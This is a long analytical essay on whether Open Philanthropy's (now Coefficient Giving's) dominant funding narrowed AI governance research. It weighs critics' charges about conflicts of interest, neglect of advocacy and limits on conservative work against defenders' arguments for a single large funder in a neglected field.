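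The corrected list still refutes the strongest version of the charge, that Open Philanthropy's money bought silence about the companies. It doesn't show whether grantees criticised the companies less than other researchers did. Testing that would require comparing what a random sample of grantees and a matched sample of researchers with other funders had written about OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. If the money mattered, grantees should have been noticeably softer on OpenAI and Anthropic. Public posts would be a poor substitute for research papers in this comparison, because an angry post about a company takes an afternoon to write, while a paper on its liability for harm may take a year.

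### What outsiders can see

Open Philanthropy used to publish its staff's relationships with grantees. In August 2017, five months after announcing its OpenAI grant, it generally stopped doing so and removed most of the old disclosures, partly to protect the privacy of staff and grantees, according to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*. It left up a few that people had already discussed in public or that were important to understanding a grant. Its internal rules are fairly strict. It asks grant investigators to disclose relatives, partners, close friends, former employers and mentors at least once a year, and its lawyers list the conflicts serious enough to require action.

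Such rules may protect the decisions, but they do little to help an outsider judge a report on Anthropic by a think tank that takes Open Philanthropy money. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, made the same complaint about the fellows in Congress and wanted full disclosure of where they came from.

The question has become more pressing now that Anthropic's staff are rich. In *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith 2026), Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, said "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". But Smith described Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic's executives and likely to be one of the two main channels for the new money, along with OpenAI's foundation. Karnofsky has noted that Anthropic employees could become major donors to the nonprofits that might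 review the company's safety claims. Anthropic's policy requires those reviewers to have no financial interest in the company.

METR has gone further. It told Transformer, whose own main funder is Coefficient, that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions, and that it has turned down donations to protect its impartiality. The Center for AI Safety and MIRI have no published policy on gifts from the companies' staff. Publishing a list of conflicts with each AI governance grant would reduce grantmakers' privacy somewhat, but it would let readers check whether research with close ties to a company was less critical of it.

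## The case that the funder neglected advocacy and politics

Some of Open Philanthropy's harshest critics share its worry about catastrophic risk but think it spent its money badly. They say it paid people to write about AI policy when the field needed advocates, and that its donors' wish to avoid controversy kept it from funding some political work. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US accused it of serving Anthropic, but most of the others blame caution or habit.

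### What Good Ventures stopped funding

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would leave "a handful of sub-causes" and, by default, take on no new causes in the near term. The sub-causes it was leaving made up less than 5 percent of its annual grantmaking and less than 10 percent of any one focus area. It said that it had grown too fast, and that each new cause took up a lot of its leaders' time and energy. It stressed that it, not Open Philanthropy's staff, had made the decision, and admitted that it was very likely passing up significant opportunities.

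Five months later, Tremlett (2024), in *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*, pointed out that neither Good Ventures nor Open Philanthropy had published a list of what they were dropping. Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy had given one example of work that Good Ventures would not fund, research on "digital minds", which asks whether AI systems might have interests that matter morally. Forum readers added others they knew of, including the welfare of wild animals and farmed shrimp.

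In the forum discussion of the decision, Moskovitz answered critics, many of whom thought he was protecting his reputation. He agreed that reputation was part of it but thought "PR risk" too narrow a description, because controversial grants also used up energy, attention and political influence, which were scarcer for him than money. He felt responsible for what his grants led to, and he had disagreed with the results too often to trust grantees or Open Philanthropy's judgement by default.

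One reader suggested that Moskovitz endow an independent body that could fund unusual work without involving him. Moskovitz had once proposed something similar, but his team told him that critics would still hold him responsible. As an example, he said that many people in San Francisco associated him with Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney he had not voted for. In 2019 he had funded unrelated work at a group that later supported Boudin.

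He would not explain particular decisions because he thought more information would only give critics more to attack. That is understandable, since he was already getting a lot of criticism, but it left people planning a new organisation to guess whether the field's largest donor would consider funding it.

### Habryka's account

Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind LessWrong, a forum that overlaps heavily with effective altruism. He has a stake in the dispute because Lightcone had lost its Open Philanthropy funding. He called the announcement misleading because, in his view, Good Ventures had blacklisted people and groups associated with certain ideas, even when they applied to do something else, rather than just leaving a few areas of work. Moskovitz replied that "broad strokes were pragmatically needed", which concedes much of Habryka's point.

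Habryka's most serious claim about AI policy was that Open Philanthropy would not fund anything even slightly right of centre. He attributed this to Moskovitz's activity in the Democratic Party. If he was right, policy groups hoping for a grant had a reason to keep their distance from conservatives even if nobody told them to. He also thought staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions, so a project had to look safe at first glance.

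He said he was speculating about people who had reasons to hide their motives, but he was confident of the broad trend. When others challenged him, he had a language model search Open Philanthropy's published grants for 2024 and concluded that they contained no counterexample, though he admitted the method was imperfect. Another forum user pointed to three grants for immigration policy work at the Niskanen Center, a centrist think tank with libertarian roots, and a 2021 grant to a criminal justice programme at the American Conservative Union. These show that Open Philanthropy had worked with conservatives before, but none concerned AI, and the American Conservative Union grant came three years before the exits.

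### Muehlhauser's answer

In a reply after the November 2024 election, Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures had told his team it was not the right funder for "some kinds" of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He said the limits were fuzzy, might change, and were far less strict than Habryka had described. His staff regularly recommended conservative projects to other donors, more than 20 of whom took their advice on catastrophic risks. He considered work with conservative audiences especially urgent. He wrote that millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, were available for it, but that after years of searching his team had found only a few proposals that were good enough.

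Habryka thought Open Philanthropy had partly caused the shortage of proposals, because potential founders of such groups had seen how little interest the main donor had. He also noted that other donors turned down most of the staff's recommendations, as Muehlhauser had said, and estimated that Good Ventures supplied at least 95 percent of the money Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser denied that estimate, particularly for his own team. Habryka then accepted that the share could be substantially lower in AI governance, which weakens his case in the field where the question of conservative funding mattered most.

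A shortage of good conservative proposals fits both accounts. On 1 October 2025 Berger announced that Good Ventures was relaxing its limits. It would consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work, case by case, and would again support research on digital minds. He did not think this changed much, since Open Philanthropy was working more with other donors by then. If the limits had put founders off, his staff should have seen more strong conservative proposals after the announcement, whereas the number should have stayed about the same if good proposals were simply rare. However, Republicans had controlled the White House and Congress since January 2025, which alone would have encouraged more conservatives to work on AI policy, so a rise in proposals would not be enough to show that the limits had put founders off.

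### Three researchers for every advocate

Jason Green-Lowe objected to the kind of work Open Philanthropy paid for, regardless of its political leaning. He ran the Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that lobbied Congress for strict AI safety laws. In seven long essays in 2025, he argued that AI companies gain most of the benefit from releasing a system early while everyone else bears much of the risk. In his view, only political pressure can change that, and research helps mainly by making the people who apply the pressure more effective.

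He compared a researcher to a surveyor on a building site, who is very useful to a thousand carpenters but nearly useless to one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each advocate persuades ten congressional offices a year, and that each new researcher lets every advocate persuade 1 percent more. With 50 advocates, another researcher would add five offices a year, while another advocate would add at least ten. Hiring the researcher is the better choice only with more than 100 advocates.

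Green-Lowe estimated from organisations' websites and LinkedIn profiles that the United States had 55.75 full-time advocates for AI governance and 202.5 researchers, or 3.6 researchers for each advocate. He counted fellows and policy analysts as researchers, counted government relations and communications staff as advocates, and divided managers and support staff between the two groups. He left out people working on technical safety, government employees, most professors and students, organisations that mainly recruit people or raise money, and anyone who wanted AI companies to make all the decisions themselves.

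Several of his other exclusions could have changed the result, but his essays give enough figures to check most of them:

| Change to the count | Researchers | Advocates | Researchers per advocate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 202.5 | 55.75 | 3.6 |
| Add all ten of his own staff as advocates | 202.5 | 65.75 | 3.1 |
| Add the 22 staff of Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI | 224.5 | 55.75 | 4.0 |
| Add 64 people at three British research groups | 266.5 | 55.75 | 4.8 |
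| Credit researchers for part-time advocacy | about 180 | about 65 | 2.8 |

The last row is his own adjustment, which assumes that researchers spend a tenth of their time on advocacy and are half as effective at it as professional advocates. The ratio stays close to three or higher however he counts, so the finding that researchers greatly outnumbered advocates seems reliable. Outsiders can't check the individual classifications, because he kept the list private to protect groups that prefer a low profile.

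But the ratio doesn't measure what Open Philanthropy chose to fund, because Green-Lowe counted staff regardless of who paid them. A think-tank analyst on a government contract counts the same as one on an Open Philanthropy grant. Green-Lowe also left out government employees, which probably excluded the Horizon fellows in Congress, whom the steering critics consider Open Philanthropy's main source of influence in Washington.

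A former colleague of his looked at grant totals instead. Groups that lobby directly received less than 2 percent of the publicly listed grants for AI safety. Because donors often keep political gifts private, the colleague put the true figure somewhere between 1 and 15 percent, with 2.5 percent as one informed guess. Open Philanthropy's public list showed one such gift, to Americans for Responsible Innovation. The totals include technical safety research, so advocacy's share of governance funding alone must have been higher.

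The multiplier argument is weakest where it assumes that research can reach policy only through advocates. According to its president, RAND influenced export controls and Biden's executive order without a lobbying campaign. Green-Lowe's side can answer that this route works only while officials are willing to listen. A later president can also revoke an executive order, as Trump did with Biden's in January 2025, whereas Congress rarely repeals a law.

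### How grantmakers chose

Green-Lowe thought donors preferred research because so many grantmakers had been researchers. He looked up the backgrounds of staff at Open Philanthropy and four other funders: Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures, the Long-Term Future Fund, and Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund. Only one person clearly had several years' experience of political advocacy. He counted five borderline cases as half an expert each and ten people with a little experience as 15 percent of an expert each, bringing the total to five. He counted the equivalent of 19 researchers, or 3.8 for each advocacy expert.

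With so few people, the ratio depends heavily on those weights. Counting the borderline cases as full political experts, and not as researchers at all, would lower it to about 2.2. Green-Lowe also counted years at a Washington think tank as research, although someone who spent them briefing congressional staff would know a good deal about politics.

Green-Lowe compared the grantmakers' ratio of 3.8 with the field's 3.6 researchers per advocate and took the grantmakers' backgrounds as the likely explanation for the field's ratio. Both figures could have a simpler common cause: the field grew out of universities and institutes such as FHI, so more researchers than advocates were available to hire, both as grantmakers and as grantees. Comparing the funders would be a better test, because they behaved differently. Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for several advocacy groups, including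 Green-Lowe's, while the Long-Term Future Fund seems to have paid for none. If background explained the difference, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's advisers should have had more political experience than the Long-Term Future Fund's grantmakers. But some of those advisers are anonymous, and Green-Lowe left them out of his census.

Open Philanthropy hired a political specialist, Melanie Harris, in April 2025, shortly after it had turned Green-Lowe down for the last time. Longview advertised for a specialist in American AI policy that June. Green-Lowe welcomed both moves but thought they came about two years late, since AI regulation had been front-page news throughout 2023.

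He also objected that none of the five funders scored applications against written criteria. He had spent five years running grant competitions for homelessness services in about 30 counties, where applicants knew in advance how many points they could earn for things like enrolling clients in health insurance. Open Philanthropy did publish a list of considerations, such as an applicant's track record and awareness of risks, but it weighed them "holistically". The Long-Term Future Fund scored each application from −5 to +5 but did not explain what earned the points.

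One grantmaker told Green-Lowe that explicit targets would invite gaming, and that groups would arrange hundreds of pointless meetings with congressional staff if funders counted them. Green-Lowe replied that funders could also score the quality of the meetings, just as inspectors of homeless shelters count the beds and check that they are clean.

His own account of the field makes that harder than it sounds. A shelter inspector can see whether people have somewhere to sleep, but he believed AI governance gives almost no feedback, because nobody will know which grants worked until a catastrophe either happens or doesn't. A scoring system would make decisions more consistent and easier to challenge, but it couldn't show whether the weights were right. It might also hurt the groups he wanted to help, because publications are easier to count than changes of mind. His former colleague complained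 that donors already favoured work with quick, concrete results, which put advocacy at a disadvantage because its effects are slow and hard to trace.

### The closure of the Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy ran out of money and stopped work in 2025. In two years, its staff had held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff, drafted a licensing law for advanced AI, and persuaded three offices to change their bills. No success could be clearly attributed to the center, and the former colleague who described this work said that nobody really knew its impact.

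In its final email to Green-Lowe, Open Philanthropy gave some reasons for its refusal. It thought highly of his group's policy ideas but doubted its political skills. It found the group's lobbying record better than expected but still not strong enough. The Long-Term Future Fund had sent only a standard rejection in 2024, though one of its managers later told him the group seemed to be blurring the line between extinction and ordinary AI failures. Green-Lowe replied with three recent articles that discussed extinction openly.

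His former colleague at first blamed donors' general dislike of advocacy. After talking to people who knew the funders, the colleague gave more weight to the group's own mistakes. The group had hired too quickly, put people in jobs that did not suit them and lacked technical expertise. Staff disagreed about its direction, and two founding members left early. No one the colleague spoke to thought the group had done harm overall.

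Several funders turned the group down, but they did not all judge the application independently, so their refusals are weaker evidence of a poor application than independent ones would be. An adviser to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had supported the group earlier, wrote that they were not a Washington insider and had mainly deferred to "what DC people told me". If other advisers asked the same people, several refusals may have rested on one or two opinions, though those opinions could still have been right.

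Another critic, writing on LessWrong, said they had seen Open Philanthropy try to block or restrain several attempts to explain AI risk bluntly to policymakers, usually because it thought the messengers were too inexperienced. The critic also thought that this had become less common and that some of the gatekeeping may have prevented harm. The critic did not name the projects, so others cannot judge whether Open Philanthropy was too cautious.

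### Donors' reasons, published and unpublished

Muehlhauser had said that his team was unsure how large the risk from AI was, which dangers mattered most, when they might arrive and what would reduce them. It had therefore put most of its money into training people and basic research rather than campaigns for particular measures.

Green-Lowe thought the time for such uncertainty had passed. He estimated that strict safety rules would cost the industry about $1 billion a year and the government $60 million. At $1 million a life, even a 0.1 percent chance of preventing a billion deaths would be worth $1 trillion. This calculation assumes that the rules would make people safer. A badly designed law could entrench the wrong approach for decades or turn AI safety into a partisan cause, and a 0.1 percent chance of equally large harm would cancel the gain. Green-Lowe and Muehlhauser both thought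 AI might kill a great many people, but Muehlhauser was less sure what Congress should do.

Tax law gives donors another reason not to fund lobbying. Donors can deduct gifts to American charities from their taxable income, but those charities can lobby only within limits. Organisations that lobby without limit are usually 501(c)(4)s, and gifts to them aren't deductible. Many foundations and donor-advised funds can't give to them at all. Open Philanthropy mentioned the tax rules in its email explaining its "especially high bar" for such groups.

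This accounts for part of the shortage, but the law allows a charity to tell congressional staff about a danger. According to the same email, the Center for AI Policy could do well at developing policy ideas and educating policymakers, and both were activities for an ordinary nonprofit. A funder could therefore have supported much of what Green-Lowe wanted with ordinary charitable money.

### Political will in 2026

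By 2026 the complaint had spread beyond Washington. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a July post by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, extends it to governments around the world. The author discloses an interest, since CeSIA does the kind of work the post wants donors to fund. The author argues that governments already have a list of sensible measures, but most senior policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. One of these measures is screening orders for synthetic DNA so that nobody can buy the ingredients of a pathogen. Almost everyone in the field supports it, but the United States still does not require it.

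The post also criticises funders for thinking it a waste of money to support a second group with the same message. Repeating someone else's work earns little credit in research, but an official may start to take a problem seriously only after hearing about it from several people who don't seem to be working together. The post suggests at least one advocate for every researcher, and perhaps three.

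Some of the post's evidence is weaker than it looks. It repeats Green-Lowe's figure of 3.6 from a year earlier without a new count. The author also searched 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI and found the word "takeover" in only one. A reader used a language model to search for the idea rather than the word and found that 108 submissions, or 7 percent, discussed humans losing control of AI. The author accepted this and added it to the post, but maintained that fewer than 1 percent discussed extinction or anything comparable.

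The number of members of Congress who had publicly discussed very advanced AI or loss of control rose from a handful in early 2023 to about 40 by mid-2026. Advocates can claim some of the credit, but the post acknowledges that Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model whose hacking ability alarmed governments in 2026, may have done more to make politicians aware of cyberattacks than all the campaign groups combined. If events persuade politicians faster than meetings do, the case for paying more advocates is weaker. Someone still has to explain to officials what an event means, though, and CeSIA's head found that many officials dismissed Mythos as marketing.

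The funder and its critics may disagree less on the main point than the dispute suggests. Muehlhauser has written that lack of political will is the greatest barrier to reducing the risk, though he added that most concrete progress so far came from people working for years out of public view. In 2026 Asya Bergal of Coefficient Giving argued that many people about to join research organisations would do more good by building groups that train and recruit others. Like the critics, she thought talented people were drawn too strongly to research, though she was not calling for more lobbying. The post's author doesn't know why funders refused the Center for AI Policy, and says their reasons "may have been good ones".

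### Research, or what people do with it

If Green-Lowe is right, the field had plenty of ideas. He listed eleven policies that researchers had proposed, often years earlier, and that nobody had turned into a detailed bill or taken to lawmakers. His complaint is about what happened after the research, and it could be justified even if Open Philanthropy had funded studies of every question in AI governance. More money for lobbying wouldn't necessarily have led to research on a wider range of subjects.

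The clearest case of narrower research is digital minds. For more than a year, Good Ventures would not fund work on the subject. The limits on conservative policy work are harder to classify because they applied to advocacy, but conservative think tanks also do research. They might study how AI will affect churches, family life or local control of schools, which left-leaning institutes are less likely to study.

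A shortage of advocates can also affect what researchers study. Green-Lowe complained that most AI governance papers did not discuss any particular law. Advocates who visit congressional offices every week hear which clause a senator objects to and what a small agency could realistically enforce, and they can pass this on to researchers. With few advocates, researchers will take more of their questions from one another.

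According to the CeSIA post, researchers have largely overlooked how to persuade officials. Its author knows of only one systematic study, by a group called Seismic, which suggests that people come to worry about catastrophic risk through problems they already care about, such as job loss or their children's mental health. If that holds for ministers and their advisers, campaigners who open with human extinction may have been taking the wrong approach.

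## The case for a single large funder

Defenders of Open Philanthropy rarely deny that it paid for a very large share of AI governance research. They argue that there would have been much less research without it, because the many varied donors critics would have preferred did not exist. Most of them, including Karnofsky, Muehlhauser and Berger, have worked there and so have an interest in the answer, but outsiders can check much of what they say.

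### The field was nearly empty

Open Philanthropy chose its causes by asking how much a problem matters, how little attention others give it, and whether a funder could make progress on it. In 2016 Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at at least 10 percent. He found only a few organisations working on its risks, most of them with ties to effective altruism. Few of their people had much experience of mainstream AI research. He wanted more institutions with policy expertise to work out what governments and companies should do, perhaps starting with nearer-term problems such as surveillance and drones.

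He was right that the field was small, since the Centre for Effective Altruism put that year's spending on AI strategy at $1.5 million. Rich donors were funding AI, but much of their money went to building the technology. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen gave $125 million to the AI research institute he had founded, and later $40 million for a computing school.

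The search for neglected problems also explains why Open Philanthropy ended up nearly alone. Berger wrote in the Stanford Social Innovation Review in late 2025 that the first dollars into a neglected field can go especially far. His example was Strep A, which kills nearly as many people as HIV/AIDS but gets about one-hundredth as much money for vaccine research. A donor who follows this reasoning will often become the largest funder of a small field without wanting to control it.

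But one donor's preferences also matter most in a small field. Suppose a donor pays for 40 research posts and will not support work on some topic. In a field of 1,000 posts, 960 people could still study it, but in a field of 50, only ten could. A donor therefore has a good reason to enter a neglected field, but also a reason to worry about being its only large funder.

Donors who look for neglected causes can keep a field's funding concentrated. After Open Philanthropy gave $55 million to CSET, the Georgetown think tank, in 2019, another donor using the same criteria would have found AI governance less neglected. That donor might have given elsewhere, although the field still had only one large funder.

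The argument is strongest against the claim that Open Philanthropy displaced research on present harms. Other foundations had raised $26 million for the ethics and governance of AI by 2017, and it is hard to see why they would have given more if Open Philanthropy had stayed out. The argument is weaker against the view that the field needed many donors, and it weakened further in 2021, when the Future of Life Institute received a $665 million cryptocurrency donation.

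Berger told Smith in 2026 that the technical safety work of groups like Redwood Research "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". That is probably true, but it shows only that the field needed philanthropy, which could have come from several donors.

### Choosing a cause and choosing conclusions

Defenders say that Open Philanthropy was free to choose its cause, just as a cancer charity can ignore heart disease without being accused of narrowing medicine. Berger goes further and argues that philanthropy should support causes with a strong ethical case but no voting majority or market behind them, such as global health and farm animal welfare. He recalled that people found it weird when Open Philanthropy took up AI risk.

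Karnofsky also explained why he left other AI problems to others. He expected automation to eliminate jobs gradually enough for people to respond, and he thought job losses were much less likely to cause a global catastrophe. People who disagree can see exactly which of his reasons they dispute, because he explained his choice more fully than most foundations do.

The comparison with a cancer charity is flawed in two ways. Governments and drug companies also spend billions on medical research, so a heart specialist whom the charity turns away can apply elsewhere. And a cancer charity does not have to assume anything that doctors dispute, whereas Open Philanthropy's choice of cause depended on a disputed claim about the future. A researcher who concluded that transformative AI was far off would have undermined the reason for the grant.

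Karnofsky called much of his own reasoning "highly debatable". Berger admitted in his 2026 letter for Coefficient Giving that he first doubted the AI work was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought, and that for years he half expected progress to slow. It didn't, and he now considers the early bets prescient. The speed of AI progress since 2016 has strengthened the case for working on AI, although it doesn't show which rules to adopt.

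Open Philanthropy had few conclusions about regulation to impose. Muehlhauser wrote in 2020 that his team did not know whether tighter regulation in America and Europe would reduce the risk of catastrophe, or increase it by favouring countries with lower safety standards. He called this "sign uncertainty", meaning doubt about whether an outcome would be good or bad. His example was a $1 million grant with a 40 percent chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise no effect. On average it produces 40 units, at $25,000 each. If the grant also has a 20 percent chance of doing 100 units of harm, the average falls to 20 units, at $50,000 each. Such doubts help explain why Open Philanthropy preferred research and training to campaigns.

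The grant to CSET is a partial exception. Open Philanthropy wrote that it believed CSET "shares our interest in caution on this front", referring to the danger of regulating AI too early. It was judging a think tank partly by its likely attitude to a policy question, which goes beyond choosing a cause. A cancer charity would be doing something similar if it preferred laboratories with a cautious attitude to surgery.

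Berger's argument about unpopular causes also applies better to research than to policy. Buying malaria nets that voters would not have paid for imposes nothing on those voters, but funding work on AI licensing may help create rules that bind everyone if legislators pass them.

### Who got the grants

Muehlhauser wrote in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021) that the "vast majority" of his governance grantmaking at Open Philanthropy had supported people who, as far as he knew, were not sympathetic to longtermism and might never have heard of it. If he was right, Open Philanthropy can hardly have picked researchers for their beliefs.

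He had little choice because there were few longtermists, and hardly any of them had the skills for AI governance. He put the number of people who would call themselves primarily longtermist at a few thousand worldwide, combining an estimate of about 6,500 active effective altruists with a survey in which 40 percent of respondents ranked the long-term future first.

His 2020 list of 37 grants allows a rough check. Sorting the recipients by their known ties to effective altruism or longtermism gives these numbers:

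| Recipients | Grants mostly for governance | Grants partly for governance |
|---|---|---|
| No obvious ties | 16 | 1 |
| Clear ties | 3 | 12 |
| Hard to classify | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 22 | 15 |

The 16 grants went to places such as MIT, Stanford, RAND, the Wilson Center and the defence think tank CNAS. The three with clear ties went to GovAI and Allan Dafoe. The 12 grants in the other column went to FHI at Oxford, the Future of Life Institute, AI Impacts (which studies how advanced AI might develop) and 80,000 Hours (a careers charity from the effective altruism movement).

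Muehlhauser's claim holds up fairly well for grants mostly about governance, where 73 percent went to recipients with no obvious ties. Across the whole list the figure is 46 percent, which is not a vast majority.

If we count money instead of grants, the answer depends on CSET, which received most of the money. Jason Matheny, the founding director, was plainly sympathetic, since he had estimated how many future lives would be lost if humanity went extinct. Helen Toner, who ran strategy, had come from Open Philanthropy. But other members of the founding team came from the CIA, the Department of Homeland Security and a military appeals court, and they probably had no such ties. Muehlhauser was describing the people who did the work, so the evidence from CSET mostly supports his description too.

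The claim answers critics who suspect that researchers must share the funder's beliefs to get grants, but it is little evidence about the range of topics. Muehlhauser's examples of helpful work include studies of chip supply chains, accidents in military competition, and ways to be confident that an AI system will behave as intended. An analyst who had never heard of longtermism could write any of these, and the field would still be moving toward the subjects a longtermist funder cared about.

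### Too few good proposals

Muehlhauser also said he could not find enough good grants to spend money as fast as he wanted. He blamed the shortage of longtermists and uncertainty about which goals would help. After hundreds of hours discussing those goals with veterans of the field, he thought they agreed even less than they had a few years earlier, including on whether faster AI progress would make catastrophe more or less likely. Research might have settled some of this, but he found it hard to define projects that people who did not think in longtermist terms could carry out.

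Outsiders could study chips or military accidents, but Open Philanthropy relied on a small group of insiders to answer the strategic questions that would decide what else to fund. Those were probably the questions on which it most needed different views.

Muehlhauser was also judging proposals by how much they would help from a longtermist perspective, so an excellent plan to audit hiring software might not have eased the shortage. And a funder partly determines which proposals people write, as Habryka argued about conservative groups. Open Philanthropy wrote, in an introduction to its approach, that the interest it shows in a cause is "a major driver" of the opportunities it finds. Its grantmakers might have seen more good proposals on neglected topics if they had first advertised funding for those topics.

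### Long bets

In an April 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky defended what he called "hits-based giving". He argued that donors should judge a grant by its expected value, weighting each possible result by its probability. By that measure, a $1 million grant certain to prevent 500 deaths is as good as one with a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000. Karnofsky suspected that a few huge successes account for most of what philanthropy achieves, so he was open to projects that were more than 90 percent likely to fail. He thought donors were well placed to take such risks because, unlike governments and companies, they don't need to win votes or make profits and can wait decades for results.

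Open Philanthropy made this kind of bet on CSET when it promised five years of funding to a think tank that did not yet exist. Georgetown University announced that the grant would create the largest American centre on AI and policy. In October 2024, the Hewlett Foundation gave CSET $275,000 for 12 months, or 2.5 percent of the launch grant's yearly average. Hewlett had given more before, and by 2024 CSET was well established. Still, a new director can persuade people to leave secure jobs much more easily with five years of funding than with one.

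Karnofsky said in a 2017 talk, published by Open Philanthropy, that large donors can create new organisations, which smaller donors might not be able to do. They can also decide quickly. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes a $10 million grant to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman start an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Staff approved it 12 days after their first conversation. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. This saves applicants months of waiting, but it also lets two people decide whether to fund a project that has nowhere else to apply.

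Muehlhauser's favourite example of what such grants might achieve is the Nunn–Lugar programme. The Soviet Union had more than 27,000 nuclear weapons when it broke up in 1991, and many people feared terrorists or hostile states would get some of them. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force, which produced a report by Ash Carter, later defence secretary, and others. Carnegie's president arranged for them to brief Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Nunn later said the report had an "astounding effect", and Carter helped draft the law that followed that year. By 2013 the programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads.

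The story shows that a modest grant for policy research can matter enormously, which is all Muehlhauser claimed for it. It doesn't support having a single funder, because two foundations paid. It is also a weak example of patience, since the law followed within months. By Carter's account, the senators and their staff were already working on a similar plan, so the report may have sped up a law they would have proposed anyway.

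Karnofsky's essay has better examples, including Katharine McCormick, who according to one history was the sole funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill, when governments avoided the subject. Unlike a treaty, though, the pill could be tested in trials. His closest parallel to AI governance is the American conservative legal movement. The political scientist Steven Teles argues that conservative donors spent years on risky, long-term projects and profoundly changed the legal profession. Karnofsky noted that he chose his examples for the size of their effects, whether good or bad. Critics could use the same example, because they fear that a few donors can change how a whole profession thinks.

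Successful bets are also easier to remember than failures, as Karnofsky acknowledged. *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, offered $1,500 for a study of Open Philanthropy's actual success rate. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* now names some disappointments, including gene-drive research that has not yet saved lives from malaria. It does not list AI governance among its hits or its failures, although Berger's letter counts the growth of the AI safety field as one of the organisation's biggest wins.

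Karnofsky compared his method to venture capital, but a start-up that one investor turns down can go to another, so the industry as a whole takes many different bets. Suppose, for illustration, that ten grants each have a 10 percent chance of success. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65 percent. If all ten depend on the same assumption about how AI will develop, they may succeed or fail together, in which case the chance of any success is only 10 percent. The expected number of successes is one in both cases, so a donor who cares only about that number has no reason to prefer variety. But if the first success matters much more than the tenth, the independent grants are clearly better, and ten donors with different views are more likely to make them than one donor is.

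In his essay, Karnofsky openly accepted a related risk. He wrote that Open Philanthropy would not put "extremely high weight" on avoiding echo chambers, because refusing advice from friends would exclude some of the people whose judgement he valued most. He promised to disclose relationships to decision-makers, look for the best counterarguments and consult staff without personal ties. These precautions are sensible, but they would matter less if there were a dozen funders with different circles of friends, because applicants could look for a funder whose circle found their ideas plausible.

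### How free the grantees were

Defenders say that grantees decided what to study, and Horizon and RAND both said so when critics questioned their independence. Open Philanthropy's own records give this some support. According to Open Philanthropy, Matheny could spend a $2.5 million gift to RAND at his discretion, as he could its larger gifts, and he put the $2.5 million into a training programme and a research fund. In his letter, Berger warned staff against the "strategic funder" trap of treating grantees almost as subcontractors.

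Sometimes, however, Open Philanthropy commissioned research for its own use. It paid the research group Rethink Priorities $612,185 for AI governance projects that might inform its grantmaking strategy. Commissioning research is legitimate, but according to the page, staff usually don't publish such contracts, so outsiders can't tell how many there were.

Grantees can also give up control without being asked to. Open Philanthropy's published guidance on dealing with grantees acknowledges that when staff suggest an activity, a grantee will occasionally respond with a major proposal to do it, even if the grantee thinks it is a bad idea. Staff therefore try to say when a remark is only a passing thought, and they need approval before expressing "strong interest" in a project. The guidance covers every cause, so it doesn't show how often this happened in AI governance. But it does mean that a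 grantee can truthfully report that nobody told them what to study, even if they changed their plans to please the funder.

### Support from outside

Defenders with no connection to the organisation are harder to find. Smith, the Semafor editor who interviewed Berger, wrote that the organisation's ties to effective altruism had helped put it "years ahead of the curve" on AI safety. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, published *Philanthropy’s Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution* (2024), whose title shows that people outside effective altruism also looked to donors to build institutions.

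Outside use of the research also supports the case. According to Coefficient Giving, the British government and the 2025 International AI Safety Report have cited Epoch AI, a grantee that publishes data on AI trends. Governments had no reason to flatter Epoch's funder, and companies had little commercial incentive to publish such data. These examples show that philanthropy produced something useful, but not that most of the funding had to come from one donor.

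### The funder asks for company

Open Philanthropy's own staff supplied much of the case against a single funder. In the October 2025 appeal, they described their share of the money as concentrated and gave technical safety research as their main example of a blind spot. They had been slow to act on the view that better AI systems made this work more productive, and were glad that the separate AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had already been paying for some of it. Coefficient Giving then raised its technical safety spending from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025.

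They gave no equally clear example for governance. The one policy gap they described, conservative work, came from Good Ventures' limits and not from the staff overlooking it.

They also claimed that they could typically find grants for outside donors that were 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as the ones Good Ventures would make with a little more money. The figure may be generous, but the reasons behind it are plausible. Lawmakers look at where a group's money comes from, so a group working on European policy gains from having European donors, and a conservative group from having conservative ones.

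Many of the best grantees also wanted only a minority of their money to come from any one source. Suppose a think tank wants to take no more than half its budget from Good Ventures and can raise only $1 million elsewhere. It can accept only $1 million from Good Ventures, even if Good Ventures would give more. For a think tank with this rule, the shortage of other donors meant less research as well as less variety.

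## How a funder can change research questions without giving orders

Grantees such as Horizon and RAND say Open Philanthropy never told them what to study. A critic can accept that and still think the money changed the field's questions, because even a funder that never speaks to its grantees decides who gets a grant, and everyone who reads the list of winners has a better idea of what to propose next year.

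A funder could have influenced research questions through the proposals it chose, the lists of topics it published, fellowships, researchers' caution, intermediary organisations or other donors copying it. Each of these would leave different evidence, and only some would push out other work.

### Which proposals get through

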